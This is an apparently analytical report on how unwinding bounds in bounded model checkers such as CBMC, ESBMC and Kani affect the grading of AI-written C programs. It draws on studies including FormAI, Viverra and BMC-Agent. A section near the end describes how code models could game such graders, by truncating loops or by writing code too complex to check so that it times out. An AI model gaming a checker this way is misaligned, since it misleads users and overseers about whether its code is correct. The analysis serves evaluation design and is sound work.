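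A grader who suspects a hidden limit can use the checker to look for it. Placing `assert(n < 100)` on the first line of the function produces a counterexample if the harness can supply an `n` of 100 or more. If the assertion passes, the harness never supplies an `n` that large. This only works if executions reach that line, which the grader can confirm by checking that `assert(false)` fails there.

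Without such a search, the verdict is hard to interpret. According to Delmas and colleagues, the conditions on which Kani's guarantees depend include sufficient unwinding bounds and adequate coverage of the function's inputs. Kani automatically checks whether the bounds are sufficient, but it cannot determine which inputs the function will receive in use. As Kani's *Loop Contracts* notes, limits on unwinding also bound the size of inputs, so a grader who can only run the check with a small k has to use a small N.

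### Shrinking the program instead of the input

The code under test can also contain a limit. In *VIVERRA*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes C programs from plain-language descriptions and adds comments that a bounded model checker has verified. They wanted to help developers understand generated code without requiring a full proof.

The language model, GPT-5.1, first lists properties that the program should have. It then writes the program, and inserts the properties as assertions in another step. The prompt specifies code that is easy to check, with no recursion or dynamic allocation and with a clear limit on every loop. If a limit is adjustable, the model should declare it at the top of the file, for example as `#define MAX_N 100`.

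Viverra uses an unwinding bound of 5 by default, so a loop that can run 100 times would fail its unwinding assertion even if the code were correct. Before verification, the model therefore reduces the constants in the program so that no loop runs more than five times on any input. Wu and colleagues call this step bound reduction. Their appendix includes the prompts for four other steps but not for this one.

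Viverra then checks the assertions one at a time. For each assertion, it runs CBMC in two configurations and ESBMC in one, in parallel, with a 60-second limit on each run, and takes the first definite answer. If an assertion does not pass on its own, Viverra checks it again with all earlier assertions as assumptions, and a success then depends on those assumptions.

Wu and colleagues define the result precisely. They write an assertion as a triple a = ⟨f, l, φ⟩, where f is a function, l is a line in it and φ is a condition. Execₖ(P) is the set of executions of program P that jump back to the start of each loop at most k times. Then:

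a is a k-bounded invariant of P if φ is true at line l of f on every execution in Execₖ(P)

This definition ignores executions that go round a loop more often, so a truncated pass would satisfy it. The reduction step is meant to close that gap by leaving no longer executions in the program, and the unwinding assertions check that it has. A successful verdict is then an input-bounded proof about the reduced program. (The definition counts differently from CBMC's command line, where a loop that runs five times needs `--unwind 6`.)

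The evaluation used 17 tasks, including sorting, finding paths through a maze and playing simple games. The model wrote 514 assertions in total. The checkers verified 474 of these outright and 5 under assumptions, while the other 35 failed or timed out.

| Task | Assertions | Verified outright | Verified under assumptions | Not verified | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 s |
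| Tic-tac-toe | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 21.6 s |
| Connect Four | 59 | 56 | 0 | 3 | 981.0 s |
| Fractional knapsack | 23 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 879.3 s |
| Sudoku (4 × 4) | 49 | 43 | 0 | 6 | 2,077.6 s |
| Addition in a given base | 23 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 12.6 s |

Most of the failures reflected limits of the checker more than bugs in the code. Wu and colleagues traced the 14 failures in the addition program to the checker's imprecise handling of certain operators, which produced spurious counterexamples. Some of the Sudoku assertions timed out because they involved the rows, columns and subgrids at once.

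The 92% success rate applies to the reduced programs, but Viverra delivers the original program with the verified comments inserted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems concern the reduced program, and that a property can hold there but fail in the original unless the reduction preserves the relevant behaviour. They describe the comments as "bounded evidence rather than end-to-end guarantees".

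The bubble sort task shows how large the difference can be. It allows between 1 and 100 integers, and the program needs one pass through its input loop for each. With at most five passes, the checkers see lists of up to five integers, or 5 of the 100 permitted lengths. One of the properties concerns the total number of swaps, which is at most 10 for five integers but can reach 4,950 for a hundred. If the program had stored the total in a single byte, which can hold values up to 255, the count would have been correct in every reduced run but could have wrapped round with 24 integers. (The program that Wu and colleagues print uses an `int`, which is large enough.)

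For the games, lowering the turn limit can make some outcomes impossible. The tic-tac-toe task asks for a main loop with a maximum number of turns, such as 1,000. If that loop stops after five turns, the first player can win only on the last turn, the second player can't win, and no game can end in a draw. With the same limit in Connect Four, nobody can win, because a line of four takes at least seven turns. Any assertion that the program reaches only after a Connect Four win would then pass, regardless of its condition.

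Changing constants can remove a bug. Suppose a program rejects inputs longer than ten bytes and copies all others into an 8-byte buffer. The buffer overflows on inputs of nine or ten bytes. If the model reduces both constants to 5, the program no longer overflows on any input, and the checker correctly reports that the reduced program is safe.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the comments help people by giving ten multiple-choice questions to crowdworkers with a background in information technology. Workers who saw the comments were more accurate on eight of the questions. On a question about the order in which a program prints the vertices of a connected part of a graph, all the workers with comments answered correctly, compared with 40% of those without. That task allows graphs of up to 100 vertices, but the checkers, limited to five iterations per loop, would have examined graphs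 of at most five. The study shows that the comments influence what readers believe about the delivered program, so the difference between the two programs matters more.

A grader could avoid the substitution by leaving the constants alone and adding the assumption `n <= 5` after the line that reads `n`. The result would still cover only short inputs, but it would apply to the code the user receives. In the example with the 8-byte buffer, raising the assumed limit to 9 would reveal the overflow. However, the checker would still have to unwind fixed-length loops in full. If the program clears a 100-element array before it reads anything, the checker needs a bound of 101 for that loop, however short the input is.

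## How bounds are chosen and what larger ones cost

Any loop that the checker can't fully unwind on its own needs an unwinding bound. Some graders raise the bound until the unwinding assertions pass, while others stop once the checker has reached every line of code. Large comparisons often use the same bound for every program. A tool can also keep increasing the bound until time runs out, and some recent systems use a language model to choose a bound for each function. These methods can give very different bounds for the same loop.

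### Raising the bound until the loops end

The procedure in Kani's tutorial, described earlier, is meant to cover every execution that the harness allows. It can still stop too early if the harness limits the input too tightly.

According to Kani's tutorial, users usually choose the input limit by balancing assurance against running time. Its buffer example took about 3.8 seconds with a limit of 100 elements, but some proofs scale poorly even to five iterations. The tutorial names parsers as a difficult case because they often behave strangely only on inputs longer than 10 to 20 characters. A harness limited to ten characters would pass without checking any of those inputs.

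### Raising it until every line is covered

Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, wrote harnesses for 73 units of C code in four embedded operating systems. They started with a bound of 1 for every loop, ran CBMC, and checked its coverage report for unreached lines. If a low bound was the cause, they raised the bound for that loop only. They considered a harness complete when it ran to the end, it covered every reachable line, and they had either fixed each memory-safety violation or traced it to an unrealistic input. None of these criteria requires the unwinding assertions to pass.

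This method keeps the formula small while still exercising all the code, and the median harness ran in 25 seconds. However, later passes through a loop often reach no new lines. In the `copy8` example, `--unwind 2` covers the whole function but allows only one write, so it misses the overflow on the ninth.

Of the 92 loops in the study that needed their own bound, 58 needed only 2 or 3. Loops over linked lists or variable-length data never needed more than 3, although the real data can be much longer. Loops with a constant number of iterations needed up to 65, as did C's string and memory functions. The study also found that this stopping rule missed some known defects.

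### One number for every program

Using a single bound treats all programs the same way and avoids tuning the settings for each one. Mahmud and colleagues used 10 for their 8,918 programs, and Viverra uses 5 by default. But the same bound can be too low for one loop and wastefully high for another. A loop that fills a table of 256 entries needs a bound of 257, while two small nested loops may take a lot of computation to unwind even 20 times each.

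In *AutoSOUP*, Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026) tested Seeker, a memory-safety verifier that gives every loop a bound of 20, on 57 functions from embedded operating systems. Seeker timed out on 23 of them and returned an error on 12. *AutoSOUP* attributes the timeouts partly to the uniform bound and partly to how Seeker models the surrounding code.

A check with a fixed bound stops too early whenever a relevant execution exceeds that bound, so the choice of bound can strongly affect how many AI-written programs pass.

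### Increasing it until time runs out

If the user sets no bound and the number of loop iterations depends on an unconstrained input, CBMC keeps unwinding until it runs out of resources or the loop counter wraps around, according to its training material. By default, CBMC passes the formula to the solver only after it has finished unwinding, so a run that stops before then gives no verdict, even on the first few iterations.

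It is more useful to do separate runs with increasing bounds and keep the result of the last run that finishes. Frânculescu (2026) recommends raising the bound slowly in *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The early runs usually add little to the total time. For bubble sort, the six runs with bounds from 1 to 50 took 7.7 seconds in total, while the run with a bound of 100 took 32.6 seconds.

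This approach reaches the largest bound that can be checked in the available time. But that bound depends on the speed of the computer and how long the loop takes to check, not on how likely a later iteration is to fail. Code that manipulates pointers is often slow to check, so it may get a low bound even if its errors appear only in long lists.

### Letting a language model choose

In BMC-Agent, a language model reads each function and chooses its unwinding bounds, optional checks and time limit. It also decides which called functions to include in full, except for some small ones that a fixed rule always includes. The model can therefore allow more time for functions that seem to need it.

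The difficulty is knowing whether the model chose a large enough bound. The safeguards Sun and colleagues list for this agent's output include a fallback to the default configuration if a proposal fails, but not a test of whether the bound is sufficient. BMC-Agent's default C checker is CBMC 5.95.1, which adds unwinding assertions only on request. Without them, a function that BMC-Agent records as "verified clean" may have been checked only for executions that stay within the bound.

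Sun and colleagues also tried a fixed configuration on 47 functions from VibeOS, the AI-assisted operating system. The number of confirmed bugs fell from 11 to 2. But the fixed configuration also stopped the model from choosing which checks to use and which functions to include, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds.

AutoSOUP gives the model a narrower task. It first raises bounds to improve coverage, then looks for loops that the checker still hasn't fully unwound. For each loop, the model predicts whether further iterations could cause a nearby memory error and, if so, estimates the smallest bound likely to expose it. It bases the estimate on details such as the buffer size and the loop condition. For `copy8`, a bound of 10 would be enough, because it allows nine complete iterations and the ninth write overflows the buffer.

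AutoSOUP accepts the new bound only if verification still finishes within the time limit (30 minutes in the evaluation) and coverage does not fall. If verification would take longer, AutoSOUP reports the bound but does not apply it. This is better than lowering the bound silently, because the user can see that a potentially relevant execution remains unchecked.

The method chooses bounds to expose errors rather than to finish every loop, so it stops too early if the model wrongly dismisses a loop or underestimates the bound. Amusuo and colleagues found one such problem with C structs, which group several fields in one block of memory. AutoSOUP chose bounds large enough to overflow a field, but CBMC reports an error only when a write leaves the whole struct. Suppose a loop writes one byte at a time to an 8-byte field with 24 more bytes after it in the struct. The ninth write overflows the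 field, but CBMC reports no error until the 33rd.

### What open-source projects do

In a survey published in November 2026, Kolyakov and colleagues examined the bounds developers use in practice. They studied 2,005 artifacts, each a harness and its configuration, from 12 C projects that use CBMC and 12 Rust projects that use Kani. Explicit bounds appear in 54% of the artifacts, with 69% for CBMC but only 25% for Kani. Of the artifacts with explicit bounds, 63% set only a global bound, which applies to every loop.

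An artifact without an explicit bound may have no loops, or only loops that the checker can unwind by itself. The checker can do this even for some loops whose number of iterations varies. In an example from the CPROVER Manual, a loop counts to 100 but may stop early, depending on the result of an unknown function, and CBMC finds the upper limit automatically.

Among artifacts with explicit bounds, the largest bound in each has a median of 2 and a maximum of 1,515. The means are higher than the median, at 15 for CBMC and 22 for Kani, because a minority of artifacts use much larger bounds. Under the counting rule both tools use, a bound of 2 lets the loop body run only once before the loop ends.

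A median of 2 is not by itself a fault. Some functions have no loops or only very short ones, and a global bound can be present without having any effect. The harness may also limit the input to a single element, or replace a called function and any loops inside it with a simpler model. For example, a harness for a packet handler might replace the checksum function with a model that returns an arbitrary number. In the survey, 45% of CBMC artifacts and 5% of Kani artifacts use such models.

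The unwinding assertions give a better indication of whether the bounds are large enough. Just two artifacts, both from a library for cellular modems, had unwinding assertions as their only failures. Artifacts that passed with these assertions on could still have harnesses that allow too few inputs, and the survey doesn't settle whether they do. Kolyakov and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers' choices are enough for the properties they want to check or mainly reduce the resources verification takes.

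Developers rarely avoid the problem by proving a property that holds for every iteration. Only three of the 24 projects contain loop invariants, the statements that make such proofs possible.

The median time for building and solving the formula was about 0.4 seconds, and 97% of completed runs needed less than a minute for these steps. The completion rate of 97.2% includes 52 artifacts that finished only after the researchers extended the original budget of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. Of the 57 that did not complete, 54 ran out of time or memory.

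These figures don't show that checking larger bounds would take little computation, because developers had already chosen sizes that worked for them. The developers of one Rust project, zerocopy, had disabled 12 proofs in their automated checks because they were too slow.

### Why the cost grows

For a single loop with a simple body, the formula grows roughly in proportion to the bound, because each extra iteration adds a copy of the body. With nested loops, the checker copies the entire inner loop into every copy of the outer loop's body. According to lecture notes from Imperial College London, if d loops are nested and the checker unwinds each one k times, the innermost body appears kᵈ times. If the loops run one after another instead, there are only k × d copies.

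| Arrangement | Copies at k = 10 | Copies at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two loops in sequence | 20 | 200 |
| Two nested loops | 100 | 10,000 |
| Three nested loops | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Raising the unwinding bound from 10 to 100 produces 10 times as many copies of each loop body when two loops run in sequence, but 100 times as many copies of the inner body when the loops are nested.

Heap operations, which use memory that the program allocates as it runs, can make each copy of the loop body more complicated as k grows, even if the number of copies grows only in proportion to k. Suppose each iteration creates a list element and then writes through a pointer `p`. If the checker can't determine where `p` points, the formula has to allow for every element it might point to. After a hundred iterations, there may be a hundred such elements, and later reads depend on which one the write changed.

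Solving time can also grow much faster than the size of the formula. Frânculescu measured this with CBMC 6.8.0 on a computer with 16 GB of memory. The table shows the running times and, for two of the programs, the number of true-or-false variables in the formulas.

| k | Binary search, time | Bubble sort, time | Bubble sort, variables | In-place merge sort, time | In-place merge sort, variables |
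|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 s | 0.07 s | 19,670 | 0.59 s | 74,829 |
| 10 | 0.06 s | 0.22 s | 93,717 | 3.95 s | 304,962 |
| 20 | 0.09 s | 0.84 s | 322,178 | 41.88 s | 1,231,491 |
| 50 | 0.24 s | 6.47 s | 1,808,615 | 3,081.84 s | 7,740,220 |
| 100 | 0.51 s | 32.58 s | 6,960,936 | Timeout | Not given |

Binary search has a single loop, and its formula grew roughly in proportion to k. The search halves the remaining range each time, so no realistic array needs 100 iterations, but the formula kept growing. Its size depends on how many copies of the loop the checker makes, not on how many iterations the program would normally run. Two floating-point programs had no loops to copy, so their formulas stayed the same size at every bound.

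For bubble sort, which has two nested loops, Frânculescu describes the growth as quadratic. Between k = 10 and k = 100, the number of variables rose by a factor of 74 and the time by a factor of 148. Exact quadratic growth would be a factor of 100. Memory use rose from 45 MB to 3.4 GB.

Merge sort's running time grows much faster than quadratically, but not strictly exponentially. From k = 20 to k = 50, the formula became about six times as large, but the run took 74 times as long. Strictly exponential growth would multiply the time by the same factor for each extra iteration, but here that factor falls from about 1.46 at the lowest bounds to 1.15 at the highest. The thesis nevertheless calls the growth exponential for both heap programs, merge sort and a conversion from a singly linked list to a doubly linked one.

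The thesis gives the same formula sizes for both heap programs at k = 5, 10 and 20, with nearly identical times. Two different programs are unlikely to match this closely, so the results may come from only one. They are still a useful example of how quickly formula size and time can grow with k, but not a general rule for heap programs.

Code length is a poor guide to verification time. Kolyakov and colleagues found that artifacts covering similar numbers of lines could differ in verification time by up to four orders of magnitude. A 2025 study of 73 harnesses by Amusuo and colleagues found that formula size accounted for 85% of the variation in running time, compared with 3% for program size. A grader therefore can't set a fair bound from line count alone.

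### Time limits as limits on the bound

A fixed time limit also limits the bound. If T(k) is the time it takes to check a program up to bound k, and the grader allows L seconds, the largest usable bound is the largest k for which T(k) ≤ L. This number varies by program and computer, and the grader may never see it.

Within the 60-second time limit that Mahmud and colleagues used, Frânculescu's computer could check bubble sort with a bound of 100 and merge sort with a bound of 20. Checking merge sort with a bound of 50 would require a limit of more than 51 minutes. If the grader used that bound with the 60-second limit, the result would be unknown.

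A check can fail to finish even when the grader knows exactly which bound is sufficient. For the function that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit integers, a bound of 94 covers every input. The function has only one loop and doesn't use the heap, but each iteration includes a 64-bit remainder operation, which takes a large formula to express in true-or-false variables. Delmas and colleagues set a one-hour limit, and Kani did not finish. To get a result, a grader would have to allow more time, restrict the inputs, or replace the unwinding with a loop contract.

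## How the chosen bound changes which AI-written programs pass

The most direct evidence comes from FormAI, two large collections of C programs written by language models. The same research group checked the first collection with a bound of 1 and the second with no fixed bound, and also compared several settings on one sample of 1,000 programs. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their defect rates can't be used to judge current code. The comparison between settings is still useful because it depends more on the checker than on the models.

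### A dataset graded at k = 1

In *The FormAI Dataset*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2023) built the first collection by having GPT-3.5-turbo write 112,000 small C programs. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "mathematical". They ran ESBMC on each program with `--unwind 1`, `--no-unwinding-assertions` and a 30-second limit. ESBMC found at least one violation in 57,389 programs, or 51.24% of the total. They reported the other 48,749 programs it processed as a single figure that combines passes, timeouts and errors.

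The programs that passed got the label "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k". With k = 1 and no unwinding assertions, these passes are truncated. If a program starts by filling an array of ten elements, its pass covers nothing after that loop.

The flag that turns off unwinding assertions is easy to overlook. The first version of *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) gave the ESBMC command without it. ESBMC inserts these assertions by default, so anyone who copied the command would probably have got failures for many programs that the dataset labels as not vulnerable.

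The group chose these settings to save time. Checking a trial sample of 1,000 programs took 31 minutes with them and 146 minutes with k-induction, which raises the bound step by step and also tries to prove that later iterations are safe. Both runs had a 30-second limit per program. With k-induction, 349 programs passed instead of 416, and 581 had violations instead of 519.

In the 2023 paper, Tihanyi and colleagues warned that a larger bound could turn a pass into a violation. But they argued that the dataset has no false negatives, since each pass only holds up to k, and recommended it for benchmarking other tools. If someone shortens the label for a pass to "not vulnerable", a tool that correctly reports an overflow in the second iteration of a loop would be marked down for a false alarm.

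A year later, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues described the problem themselves in *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024): if a violation first occurs at k = 2, a check at k = 1 returns success, "giving a false impression". For the second collection, FormAI-v2, they used k-induction with no limit on the number of steps and a time limit of 500 seconds per program. After they removed near-duplicates, the collection contained 310,531 programs from nine models. ESBMC found violations in 62.07% of them and passed 8.27%.

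GPT-3.5-turbo appears in both collections, and the share of its programs with violations rose from 51% to 65%. Some of that increase comes from changes other than the bound, because the second collection leaves out programs shorter than 50 lines and the verifier had over 16 times as long to check each program.

### The same 1,000 programs under different settings

Before grading FormAI-v2, the group tried 23 combinations of settings on 1,000 randomly chosen programs. The table shows ten of these combinations. The last column counts individual violations, since one program can have several.

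| Bound or method | Time limit | Pass | Violation | Unknown | Error | Individual violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1,000 s | 538 | 428 | 21 | 13 | 1,529 |
| k = 2 | 1,000 s | 505 | 407 | 70 | 18 | 1,638 |
| k = 3 | 1,000 s | 495 | 390 | 94 | 21 | 1,620 |
| k-induction | 300 s | 471 | 491 | 25 | 13 | 1,678 |
| k = 1 | 100 s | 536 | 421 | 30 | 13 | 1,465 |
| k = 2 | 100 s | 496 | 393 | 96 | 15 | 1,580 |
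| k = 3 | 100 s | 478 | 350 | 158 | 14 | 1,408 |
| k-induction | 100 s | 486 | 468 | 33 | 13 | 1,583 |
| k = 1 | 1 s | 487 | 323 | 177 | 13 | 911 |
| k = 10 | 1 s | 224 | 79 | 684 | 13 | 158 |

Fewer programs pass as the fixed bound rises, but the totals don't show whether the second and third iterations exposed bugs in programs that had passed. Between k = 1 and k = 2 with a 1,000-second limit, passes fell by 33 and programs with violations fell by 21, while unknowns and errors rose by 54, so every lost pass could have become a timeout or an error. The last column is better evidence that the second iteration matters, because ESBMC found 109 more individual violations at k = 2 even though fewer programs failed. Some or all of the additional violations may be in programs that had already failed at k = 1.

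The fall in the number of failing programs may be due to timeouts. Raising the bound can't remove a violation, because the formula for k = 2 includes every execution that the checker examines at k = 1. But larger bounds produce larger formulas, so the checker may run out of time before it reports the violation. The first version of *The FormAI Dataset* explains that the group kept a program's violations only if ESBMC finished within the time limit, even though the group could have kept those found before a timeout. If the group did the same in 2024, a program that failed quickly at k = 1 could become unknown at k = 3.

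With a one-second time limit, raising the bound from 1 to 10 cut the number of programs with reported violations from 323 to 79. A grader who looked only at violations would mistake this drop for much cleaner code.

Excluding programs without a verdict hides the effect of the bound. With a 1,000-second time limit, the pass rate among the remaining programs was 56% at k = 1, 55% at k = 2 and 56% at k = 3. With a 100-second limit, k = 3 had the highest pass rate of the three, at 58%. The stricter check looks more lenient because timeouts removed a larger share of its violations than of its passes.

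Separate runs with increasing bounds, as described earlier, avoid this loss if the grader keeps the violations from every run.

### What k-induction changed

The k-induction run found violations in 63 more programs than the k = 1 run, even though it had 300 seconds rather than 1,000. At most 34 of the newly failing programs can have been unknowns or errors at k = 1, so at least 29 must have passed. This is the clearest sign in the data that some programs that passed at k = 1 had violations ESBMC could find.

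The improvement seems to come from raising the bound gradually, not from the induction. Tihanyi and colleagues also tried incremental checking, which raises the bound without the inductive step. With a 30-second limit, it gave the same totals as induction: 494 passes, 448 programs with violations and 45 unknowns. A fixed bound of 2 with the same time limit gave 371 programs with violations and 129 unknowns.

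Raising the bound gradually probably helps because the checker can catch early violations with small formulas that are quick to solve, and because it can eventually get past a loop with a fixed number of iterations and check the code after it.

The k-induction results are not a perfect reference, however. As the time limit rose from 10 to 300 seconds, the number of passes fell from 500 to 471, even though any program ESBMC can prove safe in 10 seconds should also pass with 300. Either some of the reported successes were not proofs, or something else differed between the runs. Tihanyi and colleagues reported 17 bugs in ESBMC while working on the dataset, including flaws in its implementation of k-induction, which may partly explain the drop.

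The sample is also a poor guide to the full dataset. Between 47% and 50% of the sample passed under k-induction with time limits of 10 seconds or more, compared with 8% of the full dataset under the final settings. A random sample of 1,000 would almost never differ from the full dataset by that much. The group may have changed which checks it enabled, or drawn the sample from a different mix of programs.

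The 2024 paper also reports 416 passes, 519 programs with violations and 2,116 individual violations for the final settings on the 1,000 programs. The 2023 paper reports exactly the same figures for its own sample at k = 1 and 30 seconds. They are probably left over from that paper, so the table above omits them.

### Defects that appear at any bound

The k = 1 run with 1,000 seconds found 428 programs with violations, or 87% as many as k-induction found in 300 seconds. So most of the faulty programs already failed at the lowest possible bound.

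The types of error help to explain this. Of the 765,366 individual violations in FormAI-v2, 38% involved null pointers and 28% were buffer overflows on `scanf`, a C function that reads input. Neither error needs a second loop iteration to occur. A program can fail the first time it uses requested memory without checking that the request succeeded, and a `scanf` call that puts a word of any length into a fixed-size buffer can overflow on its first use. Accesses beyond the upper end of an array, which often depend on how long a loop runs, made up only 3% of violations.

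The pass rate of a model that makes fewer of these simple mistakes could depend much more on the bound. Suppose a newer model's code always checks for null pointers and limits input length. It would have fewer defects, but a larger share of them might appear only after more than one loop iteration. The model's pass rate would be higher, but a check at k = 1 would then miss a larger share of the remaining defects.

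FormAI can't be used to test how the choice of bound changes which programs pass. The newer results from Mahmud and colleagues and from Viverra each use a single bound, so they don't show how many programs would have passed with another one. Comparing the studies doesn't help much either, because their languages, tasks and checks differ.

### How rankings of models can move

In FormAI-v2, the ranking of the nine models depends on whether a grader counts passes or violations. The last column below gives the share of programs with violations, treating every program without a verdict as if it had a violation.

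| Model | Violation | Pass | Unknown | Highest possible violation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 51.3% | 12.4% | 31.8% | 87.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 52.7% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 95.8% |
| Falcon-180B | 62.1% | 6.5% | 28.7% | 93.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 8.4% | 25.9% | 91.6% |
| Falcon2-11B | 63.2% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 89.7% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.9% | 9.5% | 24.1% | 90.5% |
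| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.1% | 7.3% | 26.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 67.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 88.4% |

GPT-4o-mini has the third-lowest share of violations but the lowest share of passes. Gemma-7B has the most violations but the third-highest share of passes. (The 2024 paper ranks GPT-4o-mini third by passes and second by violations, which doesn't match its own percentages.)

Much of the difference in violation share comes from how often ESBMC finished. GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest programs, averaging 104 lines, and had the most unknown results, while Gemma-7B wrote the shortest, averaging 67 lines, and had the fewest. If 48% of each model's programs with unknown results contained a violation, the two models would have the same violation share, and at any higher percentage GPT-4o-mini would be worse. Among programs with a verdict, 93% of GPT-4o-mini's and 85% of Gemma-7B's had violations, so it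 is quite possible that GPT-4o-mini is worse, although programs that time out may differ from those that don't.

These results don't establish the order of any two models, because all nine ranges of possible violation rates overlap. The model with the highest minimum has violations in at least 67% of its programs, and the model with the lowest maximum could have them in up to 84.5%. Tihanyi and colleagues describe the differences between models as minor, while Dantas and colleagues write that defect rates in the FormAI work vary substantially across models. With this many unknowns, the data are compatible with both descriptions.

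The group suggests that violations per line may be the fairest way to compare models, and GPT-4o-mini does best on that measure. But the published rates appear to include the lines of programs that ESBMC never finished checking. Those programs add lines without adding violations, so the measure would favour a model whose code often makes ESBMC time out.

Changing the bound could change how models rank, because a higher fixed bound produces more timeouts, and these won't affect all models equally. If one model writes many nested loops and another writes mostly straight-line code, raising the bound from 1 to 10 could turn many of the first model's violations into unknowns. The first model would then rise in a ranking by fewest violations, even though its code hadn't changed.

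### Repair rates that depend on a shallow check

The bound also matters when a grader decides whether a model has fixed a bug. *A New Era in Software Security*, by Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues, describes ESBMC-AI, which sends a faulty program and ESBMC's counterexample to a language model, then runs ESBMC on the new version. They graded 50,000 FormAI programs again with no step limit and a 500-second time limit, and found violations in 63.6%.

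For the repairs, they ran ESBMC with `--unwind 1`, `--no-unwinding-assertions` and a 10-second limit. They chose the short limit so that the system could give feedback while a programmer works. The table shows the results for 1,337 programs after one repair attempt by GPT-4o.

| Original violation | Programs | Passed | Still had a violation | Unknown | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array access below the lower bound | 182 | 174 | 4 | 4 | 96% |
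| Overflow on `scanf` | 175 | 160 | 8 | 7 | 91% |
| Overflow on `fscanf` | 241 | 220 | 13 | 8 | 91% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 8 | 10 | 86% |
| Null pointer | 229 | 184 | 40 | 5 | 80% |
| Overflow on addition | 73 | 52 | 16 | 5 | 71% |
| Memory not freed | 187 | 91 | 83 | 13 | 49% |
| Array access above the upper bound | 117 | 48 | 65 | 4 | 41% |

These percentages follow from the counts. For `scanf` and addition, the published ones are about one point lower.

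A truncated pass is weak evidence of a repair, because a patch can delay a fault instead of removing it. In the system's most common failure on upper array bounds, the model just added one to a limit, for example changing 80 to 81, which left the same bug in place. ESBMC caught that example even with its shallow check. But suppose a model "repairs" `copy8`, the function that copies `n` bytes into an eight-byte buffer, by making the buffer nine bytes long. The overflow moves from the ninth write to the tenth, so with a bound of 9 and unwinding assertions off, the original fails and the patched version passes.

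With a bound of 1, a patch could pass by adding a loop before the faulty line, such as one that clears a 100-byte buffer, because ESBMC would then never reach that line.

Tihanyi and colleagues had at least three people with software engineering experience check each patch, which makes the published rates more credible than the ESBMC settings alone would. Language models fixed about 31% to 37% of the issues without the counterexample and 80% to 90% with it. This comparison may also be fairly robust, because a shallow check would probably inflate both rates. A shallow check is riskier in an automated pipeline that uses the same settings without human review.

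### A fixed configuration on VibeOS

In the most recent comparison, the VibeOS experiment described earlier, BMC-Agent confirmed 11 bugs when a language model configured the checker but only 2 with a fixed configuration. The experiment covered 47 functions from four modules, which handle program files, graphics, memory and strings. The fixed configuration also produced only 6 candidate bugs, compared with 26, so it mostly missed the bugs before any filtering.

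The choice of checks probably mattered more than the bound, though the bound may have contributed. Of the 21 confirmed bugs in all of VibeOS, 13 were numeric errors such as overflows and faulty shifts. In one example from Sun and colleagues, code rebuilds a 32-bit number using `p[3] << 24`, which can push a bit into the sign position. That expression contains no loop, so a checker can find the error with any bound if the relevant check is on.

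The scoring also favours the full system, because Sun and colleagues used that system's 11 confirmed bugs as the reference set. A fixed configuration could match its score but never beat it. To test the bound alone, they would need to keep the model's choice of checks, included functions and time limits, and replace only its unwinding bounds with a single number.

A different experiment avoids part of this problem because the answers are known in advance. Each of its 29 Linux driver tasks has an error that some execution can reach. CBMC alone found 10 of the errors and reported unknown for the other 19, so it passed none of the faulty programs. BMC-Agent, using CBMC as its checker, found the same 10 errors and 8 more. The whole setup changed here too, but the experiment confirms that the same checker can give quite different results depending on how it is configured.

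### What a known bound could reward

The FormAI models wrote their programs without seeing any verdicts, so the datasets can't show whether models adapt to a bound. But developers may train models on a checker's results, or generate several programs and keep the ones that pass. ESBMC-AI already repeats its repair step until ESBMC reports success, and the FormAI group recommends its second dataset for training language models. In such settings, the details of the bound would presumably become part of what the model learns.

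Suppose that of 1,000 programs, 600 are correct, 300 fail in the first iteration of a loop and 100 fail only in the twentieth. A grader with a bound of 10 and no unwinding assertions passes 700 of them. This filter is useful because it reduces the share of faulty programs from 40% to about 14%, but the remaining faults all appear only in the twentieth iteration. Training a model on those 700 programs teaches it to avoid early failures but gives it no signal about late ones. This can happen without deliberate evasion or any information about the bound.

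Turning on the unwinding assertions removes that advantage, because the 100 programs with late faults no longer pass. Correct programs with loops of 20 iterations don't pass either. The easiest way to pass is now to write short loops with fixed limits. That can improve the code, since such loops are easier to check and often easier to read, but it is a problem if the task needs more iterations. A model asked to add up a list of any length could write a function that reads only the first four numbers and still satisfies every generic check.

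If a grader counts unknowns as failures, small and simple programs do best. Tihanyi and colleagues note that a program that only prints "hello world" has no vulnerabilities, and they ask whether the programs that passed were written more carefully or just took no user input. If the grader leaves unknowns out, a model can improve its score by making its faulty programs too hard to check, for example by adding nested loops or long chains of pointers.

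A grader can make these strategies less effective by choosing the bound after the model has written the code, or by varying it between runs. Rechecking a random sample of the passes with a much larger bound and more time would also help. The grader should record what happens to each program, because totals like those for the 1,000 FormAI programs don't show whether a pass became a violation or a timeout. If many of the sampled passes become violations, the original bound was too low for that model's code, even if it was high enough for an earlier model's.

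## Defects that appear only beyond the bound

A recheck with a larger bound may find nothing, depending on what triggers the remaining defects. Some appear with one more loop iteration than the grader allowed. Others appear only with an array of a billion elements, and a loop that never ends will exceed any bound.

### What triggers a late defect

The table groups defects that appear only beyond the bound by what triggers them. `copy8` is the earlier example function that copies `n` bytes into an eight-byte buffer. The last column lists a change to the check that exposes each defect sooner.

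| Trigger | Example | Smallest failing case | How to expose it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buffer fills up | `copy8` | 9 writes | Base the bound on the buffer's size |
| A string is too long | A name copied into a 32-byte field | 32 characters, plus the terminating zero | Allow strings longer than the field |
| A counter or sum overflows | An 8-bit count of list elements | 256 elements | Start the counter at any value |
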